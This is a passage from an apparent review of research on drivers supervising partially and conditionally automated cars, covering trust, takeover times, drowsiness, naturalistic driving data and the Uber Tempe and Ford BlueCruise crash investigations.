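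Drivers of a Level 2 car have a harder task, because the car may not issue a takeover request. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers' trust in a reliable system rose slightly over the early drives and then levelled off. The system failed at the end of the last drive. Of the 22 drivers, 19 intervened only after they had passed a speed-limit sign and were breaking the limit. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit the obstacle. The late responses are consistent with over-trust, but attributing them to repeated use would require a comparison with drivers on their first drive.

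If trust controls attention, a failure should make people more careful. Bianchi Piccinini's drivers reacted faster the second time the cruise control failed to respond to a braking van. But in Victor's second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane after 15 minutes, six of the 16 drivers did not correct it, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 still hit the bag. One explanation is that people learn only about the particular fault they have seen, so they learn little about obstacles from a drift. Another is that 15 minutes without a fault restored their trust. The first explanation would make a personal model harder to build, because one number for trust would not be enough.

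### Reminders, training and status displays

In Victor's second experiment, a reminder appeared when a driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds or for most of a 12-second period. If the driver ignored it, the car gave a second warning and slowed gently. For the typical driver, 7.0% of off-road glances lasted more than two seconds, compared with 11.3% in the first experiment, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. The second group had also read fuller instructions, so the reminders may not account for the whole difference. Almost a third of the drivers still crashed.

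Adding a reminder to hold the wheel made no detectable difference to crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 in the same experiment who did not have to. Because the groups were small, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the requirement runs from 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 more. The result counts against the idea that keeping hands on the wheel is enough to prevent crashes, but a useful benefit is still possible.

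Training did not reliably prevent crashes either. Most drivers in the third experiment took their class between one day and two weeks before the drive, and the class stated explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road. Even so, 27% of them crashed, compared with 31% of those who had only read the manual. Victor and colleagues suspect that trust gained during a smooth drive can override what people learned beforehand.

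Practising what to do may work better than learning facts about the car. In *Driver training for future automated vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) taught one group of experienced drivers a checklist called CHAT (check, assess and takeover) and gave another group an operating manual. In a Level 3 simulator, the drivers taught the checklist behaved more measuredly and better understood the car's capabilities and limits. However, drivers need a cue to start the checklist, such as a takeover request, and a silent failure doesn't provide one.

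A third approach is to show drivers how well the system is working. Half of Large's participants had a display that coloured the car's sensors green, amber or red. In Thursday's emergency, they looked up and put a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than the others, a substantial gain when drivers have ten seconds' notice. But they did not check their mirrors more often, so they may have got into position sooner without knowing more about the traffic. The display also gave a clear warning of sensor failure, which a car can do only if it detects a problem. The display could not have helped with an object that the sensors missed.

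There is little evidence on how long any of these effects last. Victor's reminders worked throughout a 30-minute drive, the test of the classroom training came at most two weeks later, and Large's display still helped on the fourth day. Drivers may respond differently after dismissing the same message every morning for six months.

### How far the results carry over to ordinary driving

Failures are much more common in these experiments than on the road. In Bianchi Piccinini's experiment, the cruise control failed in a third of the braking events, and Victor's drivers met their obstacle within 35 kilometres. For comparison, Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish rate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39 million kilometres. People who meet failures this often probably become more watchful than a car's owner would, which would make the experiments understate inattention.

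The lack of danger probably biases the results in the other direction. A simulated van cannot hurt anyone, and the obstacles in Victor's study were soft. Some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag said they had chosen not to intervene. Test leaders were also in the car, one of them as a safety driver. These biases may not cancel out, so the 28% crash rate is a poor guide to real roads. The finding that trusting drivers reacted later is more reliable, because it compares people who faced the same artificial conditions.

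The samples are narrow as well. Greenlee tested students, and Large's participants were mostly university staff and postgraduates with an average age of 32. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* tracked the eyes of young men at a desktop simulator. Victor's and Bianchi Piccinini's drivers averaged over 40, but they were Volvo employees, who may trust a Volvo more than other people do.

Short exposure may be the most serious limit on predicting an owner's behaviour from these experiments. *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* divides adaptation into phases: the first encounter lasts one to six hours, learning takes three to four weeks, trust develops over one to six months, and further adjustment continues for up to two years. Large's experiment was unusually long, but its participants had only about 100 minutes of automated driving over the week, so measured by time in use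 they did not get past the first encounter.

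## Experiments on how drivers take back control

In most takeover experiments, a person in a driving simulator does a side task until an alert sounds, and then has to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres. This figure is an average of 520 group averages, so it hides most of the variation between people, and it doesn't measure how well they drove afterwards.

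### The stages of a takeover

A driver who gets a takeover request has to notice the signal, leave the side task, look up, bring hands and feet to the controls, work out what the traffic is doing, decide what to do, act, and then steady the car. Researchers can time some of these steps directly, such as when the eyes first move or the hands reach the wheel. Zhang and colleagues pooled only the total time up to the driver's intervention, but their comparisons still give a rough idea of how long some stages take, because anything that makes one stage harder tends to lengthen the total.

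| Stage | What makes it harder | Added takeover time | Added distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the signal | A visual alert without sound or vibration | 1.41 s | 39 m |
| Leaving the side task and reaching the controls | A handheld device | 1.33 s | 37 m |
| Looking up | A visual side task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s | 8 m |
| Reading the traffic and deciding | Other vehicles nearby | 0.49 s | 14 m |

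The figures for visual alerts and for traffic come from only four or five studies each. The rows also cannot be added together, because the stages overlap. A driver can reach for the wheel while looking up, or put down a phone while the alert is still sounding. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, moving the arms from a side task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alert, especially when the arms had to move far. That leaves some drivers time to assess the road while their hands are moving. Others record short takeover times because they start to brake before they have understood what is ahead.

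Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, so it doesn't include the time taken to steady the car. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues counted a car as stable once its sideways deviation had stayed within 10% of its peak for 2.5 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 70 metres in that time.

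*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and Engström, 2019) reviewed the experiments and concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they respond to emergencies in manual driving, but with a delay. Developers of simulated drivers may therefore be able to reuse existing models of braking and steering and concentrate on what causes the delay.

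### Side tasks and traffic

Holding something matters much more than looking at something. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers should not use handheld devices at all if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option. They also fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while the others stay the same. The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so its effects multiply:

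takeover time = 2.15 s × 1.26 (if holding a device) × 1.20 (if there is other traffic to consider)

A driver at Level 3 or above who is looking at a hands-free side task and hears an urgent alert on an empty road would take 2.15 seconds to take back control. The same driver holding a phone in traffic would take about 3.25 seconds, and the car would travel 90 metres instead of 60.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, side tasks that only require listening or thinking did not significantly change the average takeover time. Wang and colleagues, however, found that drivers with a higher workload took longer. Their 42 participants did memory, arithmetic and navigation tasks and rated how demanding each drive had been. Zhang and colleagues classified the tasks instead, so the two findings are compatible if the same task is easy for one person and exhausting for another. A personal model would then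 need to estimate how hard someone is working, not just detect which app is open.

The effect of traffic on takeover time seems to level off as traffic gets denser. In a 2016 experiment that Liang and colleagues include in their review, younger drivers with no side task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. Perhaps having to look for a gap causes most of the delay, and a few more cars add little. A phone conversation changed the averages by less than 0.4 seconds.

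Taking back control may be harder on city streets than on motorways. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 people listen to music, watch videos, or read news and summarise it aloud. Takeovers took longer on city streets. Liu and colleagues call summarising the news the most disruptive task, but on city streets takeovers took slightly longer with the videos. Only 12 or 13 people remained in the main comparisons after they removed invalid data, so the ranking of the tasks is uncertain.

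### Drivers who have more time take more time

In studies that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when they had the long budget. The review by Liang and colleagues lists an experiment at 60 km/h that shows how takeover time varied across a wide range of budgets.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left before the limit |
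|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers given a longer time budget used only a small part of the extra time, so they had more time to spare when they took over. In another experiment, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. When drivers have time, they check the mirrors and adjust the seat before they take the wheel. A long takeover time can therefore mean either that the driver was unready or that the driver was careful and saw no need to hurry. This complicates any prediction of *T*, the time a driver needs to resume safe control, because researchers usually observe the time that drivers chose to take. A takeover time measured with one time budget may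 also be wrong for another, which is a problem for any system that adjusts the budget to the driver.

Experimenters have often used a time budget of seven seconds, or 194 metres at 100 km/h. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers given seven seconds still have poor awareness of the situation, and that this budget may be too short for most drivers on real roads. The budgets that individual studies recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average they leave six seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, or about 240 metres in total at 100 km/h. The studies used different tests of what was sufficient, so this average describes current practice and is not a safety standard.

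### Age and practice

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though some of the studies compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70. They suggest that older drivers react more slowly but make up for it by being cautious, taking over promptly even when there is no need and getting less absorbed in side tasks.

The two experiments on age in the review by Liang and colleagues had different results. In the 2016 experiment with traffic and phone calls, older and younger drivers were about equally fast at urgent takeovers. In a 2018 experiment, a non-urgent alert interrupted people who were reading, and the older group took 4.33 seconds while the younger group took 3.61. This doesn't fit the idea that older drivers hurry unnecessarily. They may have used the available time to prepare, in which case the extra 0.7 seconds doesn't indicate danger. Either way, a car's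 system could infer little about a driver from age alone.

Practice has a clearer effect. People took over about one second sooner the second time than the first. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. People also responded about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the request, for example from the weather or a regular schedule.

Practice matters when interpreting this literature, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. Wang's participants each did 21 takeovers after a practice drive. Someone who owns a Level 3 car may go months without an urgent request, so their takeover time is probably closer to that of a participant on the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues think that preparing and training drivers would achieve more than inventing new kinds of alert. To know how often an owner would need to practise, researchers would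 have to bring participants back after months without a takeover.

### A fast first input can be a bad takeover

A shorter takeover time does not always mean a better takeover. For example, two drivers might be travelling at 100 km/h when an alert sounds for a crash blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. The first brakes as hard as possible after 1.5 seconds, without looking in the mirror. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car stops 105 metres short of the crash, in a motorway lane with traffic coming up behind. The second driver takes over better despite taking twice as long, checking the mirror, seeing a gap and beginning to change lane after three seconds, still 111 metres from the crash.

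The first driver would also score better on a common measure of safety. *Time to collision* is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed of approach, and researchers often treat a high minimum value as a sign of a good takeover. The first driver's never falls below 5.5 seconds, while the second driver's has fallen to four seconds when the lane change begins. The review by Liang and colleagues cites the objection that drivers can achieve a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly. It found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature and no agreed standard. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same alert if one uses a measure that favours early braking and the other uses one that favours smooth driving.

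Drivers who take over quickly often control the car roughly. According to Zhang and colleagues, several studies found that drivers under mental load or with short time budgets responded quickly but braked or steered sharply. McDonald and colleagues list time budget, repeated exposure, silent failures and handheld tasks as the factors that significantly affect takeover time. These factors also affect how well drivers control the car afterwards, as do trust, fatigue and alcohol. An experiment that timed only the driver's first input could therefore miss much of the harm that alcohol does.

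Wang and colleagues found that drivers who trusted the automation more took over better, which seems to contradict Victor's test-track experiments, in which only drivers with high trust crashed. The results may differ because the drivers trusted the car to do different things. Victor's drivers expected the car to avoid an obstacle, and it did not. Wang's drivers were at Level 3 and always got a request ten seconds before the automation switched off, so they were right to trust the car to warn them. A good takeover may also have raised their trust, because they filled in the questionnaire after each takeover, although Wang and colleagues told them to answer about the period before it.

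### Awareness and spare capacity

Drivers may take over quickly but poorly because starting to respond and responding well depend on different things. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* by measuring situation awareness separately from *spare capacity*, which is what a driver can do minus what the task demands.

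Liang, Kästle and colleagues had 57 drivers approach a crash on a simulated two-lane motorway at 100 km/h, with seven seconds to take over. The experiment tested every combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three memory tasks. In the two harder tasks, a blue box moved around a screen and drivers had to press a button when it returned to where it had been one or two moves before. This produced 466 usable takeovers of widely varying difficulty. The team then used machine learning to predict each aspect of the takeover from the driver's age, experience and driving style, and checked how much the predictions improved when they added awareness or spare capacity.

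| What the model predicted | Reduction in error from adding awareness | Reduction in error from adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9% | 3% (not significant) |
| Time to look back at the road | 10% | 1% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Sharpest steering | 3% (not significant) | 10% |
| Hardest braking | 3% (not significant) | 13% |

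Awareness mattered most for quick, almost reflexive responses, and spare capacity for the first deliberate input and how smoothly people drove after it. Drivers with less spare capacity took longer to make that input, then steered and braked more sharply. Neither measure improved the prediction of minimum time to collision, which depended mainly on stable traits such as age. Older drivers tended to keep a larger margin.

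The result for spare capacity is weaker than it looks, because drivers rated their capability and the difficulty of the task after each takeover. Someone who has just braked in a panic will probably say the task was hard. The eye-tracking measures of spare capacity have a similar problem, because they include how long drivers looked in the side mirrors, and recording continued until the lane change was complete. A long look in the mirror delays the steering whatever the driver's capacity, so this measure may partly reflect how the driver carried out the takeover.

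A car would have to estimate the driver's spare capacity before the takeover request, without asking the driver. Even with all the questionnaires and eye-tracking data, the predictions of takeover time were off by 0.88 seconds on average, during which the car would travel about 24 metres.

### The slow tail

If a car gives drivers only enough time for an average takeover, the slowest drivers will not have enough. Takeover times are skewed, with many fast responses and a few very slow ones. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median. Zhang and colleagues also found that groups with a higher mean takeover time had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. Anything that slows the average driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers even more.

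The means and standard deviations from the 2016 experiment on traffic and phone calls are enough to estimate the slowest times if individual times follow a log-normal distribution. This is a skewed distribution in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve.

| Younger drivers | Mean (standard deviation) | Estimated share slower than 5 s | Estimated share slower than 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
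| Light traffic, no side task | 2.58 s (0.97) | 2.3% | 0.17% |
| Dense traffic, phone conversation | 3.66 s (1.24) | 13% | 1.7% |

The mean rises by 42%, but the share of drivers who need more than seven seconds rises about tenfold. The exact percentages depend on the assumed curve. They may also be too low, because the experiment gave drivers only seven seconds before a collision and so could not record slower responses.

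Studies usually leave out drivers who never respond, which makes the published average takeover times too short. These are the drivers for whom the car most needs a fallback manoeuvre. Yet *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that most takeover research still reports only means. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover, and say their own analysis cannot establish what time budget is safe. They give a driver who has fallen asleep as an example of an extreme case that might cause a crash.

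### Drowsy drivers

Automation can make a tired person sleepier. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, dozed off more often and reacted more slowly when they supervised a self-driving vehicle than when they drove manually. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a paper on scent as an early warning, cites several studies in which sleepiness rose during long automated drives, particularly monotonous ones.

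Closing the eyes before a takeover delayed the driver's first response by 1.19 seconds, or 33 metres of travel, compared with staying alert without a side task. That figure comes from only a few studies and does not cover the driving that follows, where the danger may be greater. Wörle, Metz and colleagues, in *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, compared drowsy drivers with drivers who had just napped, during ten minutes of manual driving. Both groups held their lane and speed badly at first. The drivers who had napped soon recovered their lane-keeping and drove more slowly to compensate, but the drowsy drivers did neither. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep in automated driving*, likewise found that drowsy people drove worse the longer they continued.

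A driver monitoring system that only checks whether the eyes are open would rate a drowsy driver as safer than a sleeping one, even though it might be better to let the drowsy driver nap and then give a long enough warning.

### Waking up to drive

Many people would rather be woken to drive on than have a Level 4 car park itself when it reaches the end of the conditions in which it is permitted to drive. *The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving and User Preferences* (2026) describes an online survey of 280 people, of whom about 42.5% said they would sleep during an automated drive. About 40% of all participants wanted the car to wake them in advance so that they could drive on without stopping. Those who wanted an early alarm asked for an average of 7.7 minutes' notice, in which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 13 kilometres.

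Experiments suggest that drivers need minutes to recover from sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) used brain recordings to confirm that 31 drivers were asleep, then woke them and tested them 15 seconds later. The drivers made more errors than when they were alert. Their lane-keeping was very poor for three minutes, or about five kilometres at 100 km/h, and their speed was unsteady for at least ten minutes.

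Estimates of the time people need to take over after sleep differ because researchers have measured different things. *Resync* (2021) summarises two of Wörle's experiments as showing that 60 seconds should be enough, with reactions about three seconds slower than normal. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, put no time pressure on nine people who had napped in a simulator. Over 33 drives, the participants took a minute and a half on average to switch off the automation, and three and a half minutes at most. They could probably have done it faster if hurried. But taking over within 60 seconds doesn't make someone fit to drive, because their lane-keeping may stay poor for another two minutes.

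How deeply a driver was sleeping also matters. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then let them nap in a simulator for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. An alarm gave them 30 seconds to take over before the car stopped. The length of the nap made little difference, but people made more driving errors after waking from the middle or deep stages of sleep. Takeover time was clearly longer only after the lightest stage, so measuring it alone would have made deep sleep seem like less of a problem.

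After people woke from the deeper stages of sleep, their brain activity still looked sleepy but their heart rate was raised, possibly from stress. A system that relied on heart rate could therefore classify a groggy driver as alert. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues found in *Strategic naps in automated driving* that a nap makes driving worse at first and improves it only later, and they doubt that NASA's practice of planned naps will transfer well to cars. Under airline guidelines, pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. In 2011, an Air Canada first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed.

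A Level 4 car can often follow the pilots' rule before a planned handover by waking the passenger early, or by parking and waiting. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car gets far less time. The standard warning at that level is ten seconds, according to Diederichs and colleagues.

### What simulators can establish

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. A simulator lets researchers put every driver in the same crash scenario, change one thing at a time and test sleeping drivers without endangering anyone. That makes simulators good for comparisons, such as whether a handheld phone makes drivers slower to take back control. Zhang and colleagues think such effects probably go in the same direction on the road, even if the number of seconds differs.

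Making the simulator more realistic did not significantly change average takeover times, but people may still respond more slowly in any simulator because they feel safe. The review by Liang and colleagues cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers may have been watching the road, while many simulator participants were busy with side tasks, so the short average doesn't prove that simulators slow people down.

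Participants also know that a takeover is coming soon. In the experiment by Liang, Kästle and colleagues, the request came 30 to 60 seconds into each drive, whereas a car's owner may have been travelling for two hours before a request comes.

Rare failures are the hardest to study this way. If nobody fails to respond in *n* independent takeovers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For 466 takeovers, that limit is one in 155. In practice it would be higher, because the same 57 people made all the takeovers, so they weren't independent. Even if all 4,556 participants in the meta-analysis had each responded to a single request, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,500. A carmaker with a million cars on the road needs to know about much rarer failures.

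## Evidence from public roads, from assisted cars to Level 4 test vehicles

On public roads, researchers can observe drivers who do not know that a failure is coming and who could be hurt by it. But researchers cannot control what happens, and they often learn only about the trips that ended badly. Most of the evidence concerns Level 2, because people own millions of Level 2 cars and very few Level 3 ones. Evidence about how attention changes as drivers get used to a car, and how they regain control just after looking up, also applies to Level 3. The Level 2 evidence shows little about how people respond to a takeover request, because Level 2 drivers mostly take over without one.

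### Takeovers recorded in ordinary cars

The largest set of recordings comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, which covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip contains 20 seconds of road video and vehicle signals, centred on the moment the assistance switched off. Many of the drivers were volunteers who use openpilot, open-source software that can either drive the car or just log what the factory system does. Factory systems were driving in about two-thirds of the clips.

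In 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lane, or stopping for a light or a sign. The researchers excluded these takeovers as weak evidence of inattention, because the driver had decided to do something the system could not do. They kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car carried on in its lane or behind another vehicle. The division between the two groups is rough, as the labels agreed 79% of the time when the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels.

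In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the assistance switched off. The gap was typically less than a tenth of a second, as expected if pressing the brake switches the system off. These drivers received no takeover request, so researchers cannot use the recordings to calculate a takeover time comparable with those from simulators.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

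A low point in the time to collision shortly after the takeover is less alarming than it sounds, because it is compatible with competent driving. Suppose a gap of *s* metres is closing at *c* metres a second and the vehicle ahead holds its speed. Steady braking harder than *c*²/(2*s*) avoids a collision, but the time to collision starts to rise immediately only if the braking exceeds *c*²/*s*, which is twice as hard. With a 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second, the thresholds are 1.25 and 2.5 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at 2 metres per second squared avoids the collision, but the time to collision keeps falling for the first 1.1 seconds. The researchers estimate that about three-quarters of these conflicts were resolved within five seconds.

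The team also reviewed 749 takeovers with small safety margins or violent movements. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 40% of those the time to collision dropped below two seconds after the takeover. In 97 of the rapid approaches, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video but was missing from the car's logged signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. These cases resemble the silent failures that experimenters stage in simulators, although the recordings are not enough to determine whether a sensor or the software was at fault.

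Some drivers seem to have been watching how the car approached the vehicle ahead. They were more likely to take over when it closed in faster, relative to the gap, than a model of human braking would have. But the camera faced the road, so the footage doesn't show whether a driver who braked late had been looking at a phone. The data leave out drivers who should have taken over but never did. People who install driving software in their own cars are also probably more interested in its faults than most owners are.

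### How attention changes as owners gain experience

Two American groups, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), have put cameras inside cars. In a trial the two groups published in 2021, Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 people for four weeks. Ten of them had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or letting go of the wheel, as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Because only ten people drove the Volvo, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

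MIT's longer-running project has recorded 122 participants over 511,000 miles, or about 820,000 kilometres. Morando and colleagues used its recordings to examine 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, and their glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than when they drove manually. They did not make up for this with longer looks ahead.

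A 2024 IIHS study suggests that drivers learn how the monitoring works as well as how the car drives. Fourteen people who had never used Autopilot drove with it for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles. The car reminded them to pay attention 3,858 times, about once every three miles. Around half of the time, the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Over the weeks, drivers got better at responding to a reminder before it escalated, but they also spent more of the time around reminders looking away or with their hands off the wheel. A carmaker that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

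Attention should also decline at Level 3, where Large's simulated commuters looked at the road less by the end of the week, which they were allowed to do. The lesson about reminders may be more useful at Level 3. A car that checks whether its user is still reachable could train that user to tap a button without looking up, and would then record prompt responses from someone who is not ready to drive.

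### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to the public broadcaster AZPM. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, had video of the operator's face as well as the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is therefore the most detailed public account of someone failing to supervise a car meant to drive itself.

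The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, which could drive a mapped 18-kilometre route without help. The operator's job was to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 72 km/h at night, on a dry road with street lighting.

| Time before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
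| About 6 s | Drove on at a steady speed | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switched its classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and predicted each time that she would stay out of its path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 s | Detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
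| 1.2 s | Recognised that a collision was imminent and held back from braking | Kept looking down |
| About 1 s | Continued to hold back | Looked up |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Had not yet touched the controls |
| 0.02 s | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |
| Impact | Struck the pedestrian at 63 km/h | Braked 0.7 s afterwards |

The car's system tracked the woman for more than five seconds but did not detect that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either stationary or moving along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

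Uber was also worried about false alarms, so when its system detected an emergency, it suppressed its own braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator. If the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit after that second, it slowed gently and sounded an alert instead of braking as hard as it could. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, and the factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the factory system would have performed.

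An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to stop. The pedestrian was 107 metres away when the radar first detected her, and nothing blocked the view. On that road the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared and stop within 22 metres. An attentive operator would therefore have had slightly more than four seconds to start braking, longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in simulators. When the operator looked up, the pedestrian was about 19 metres away, and the car would have needed 20 metres to stop even with instant full braking.

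This calculation assumes that the operator would have decided to act as soon as the pedestrian was visible. But Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. An operator watching the road would therefore have had to judge whether the car was about to slow down. Victor's drivers got this judgement wrong on the test track, even though they were looking at the obstacle.

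#### The operator's attention before the crash

The operator had been inattentive long before the crash. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console. Phone records show that a television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier on the same street. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

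About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She later failed to notice a danger that came without a warning. One takeover with no hazard ahead proves little, but it fits the distinction between Level 3, where the car is designed to alert the driver when a takeover is needed, and supervised testing, where the driver cannot rely on an alert.

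She had driven this route in automated mode 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Even if all 73 of her runs had gone without a failure, they could rule out only failure rates above about 4% per run. Her experience was enough to make the car feel safe, but not to show that she did not need to watch the road.

Uber could have noticed the operator's inattention through the camera it had pointed at every operator. Its policy was to fire anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also recently taken the second operator out of the cars, which gave the remaining one more to do and left nobody to notice lapses. The operator had no reprimands on file and had earned a performance award a few months earlier.

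The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Marc Green, a specialist in human error, disagrees in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine laps, and that it makes no sense to call the person who suffered it the cause. "Inevitable" is too strong for someone who was streaming television, since people in Parasuraman's experiments monitored well when they had no competing task. But the NTSB itself described prolonged visual distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", and a company should design for an effect it can expect. After the crash Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

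### Ford BlueCruise

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 that closely resemble Victor's experiment, in which the car in front swerved to reveal an obstacle. Each involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways.

In San Antonio, Texas, a car swerved out of the centre lane at night, and the Ford behind it hit a stationary Honda at 120 km/h, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, a car swerved around two stationary vehicles, and the Ford behind it hit them at 117 km/h in roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h. The drivers of both stationary vehicles died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

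Ford's design was part of the reason the cars did not slow down. Above 105 km/h, the cruise control ignores vehicles that it has never detected moving, because radar and cameras can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The owner's manual warned that the system was not for avoiding crashes, but it did not mention this limit. Owners were also unlikely to discover it, since they seldom meet a stationary car in a motorway lane. They would have learned from hundreds of trips without a problem that BlueCruise copes with traffic, but not whether it stops for a wreck.

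The driver monitoring system was on in both cars. It warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds, but a brief look ahead reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.5 seconds, glance up for half a second, and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 150 metres during each look away. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver had repeatedly looked away, probably at the navigation screen, and had looked at the road only briefly in between. The problem in Philadelphia was that the system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

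The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. The gaze data support the distraction well, but the overreliance is an inference, because people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually, and investigators cannot measure what a driver believed. The Philadelphia crash is even weaker evidence. The driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and was driving about 43 km/h over the limit, so the crash might have happened in an ordinary car. In March 2026, Newsday reported that a criminal case against the Philadelphia driver was still pending.

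The NTSB asked Ford to have BlueCruise add up short glances over a longer period and detect phones in the driver's line of sight. Ford told CNN, in a report that KTVZ carried, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford's statement can be consistent with the NTSB's request, since the timer worked as Ford had designed it.

### Tesla

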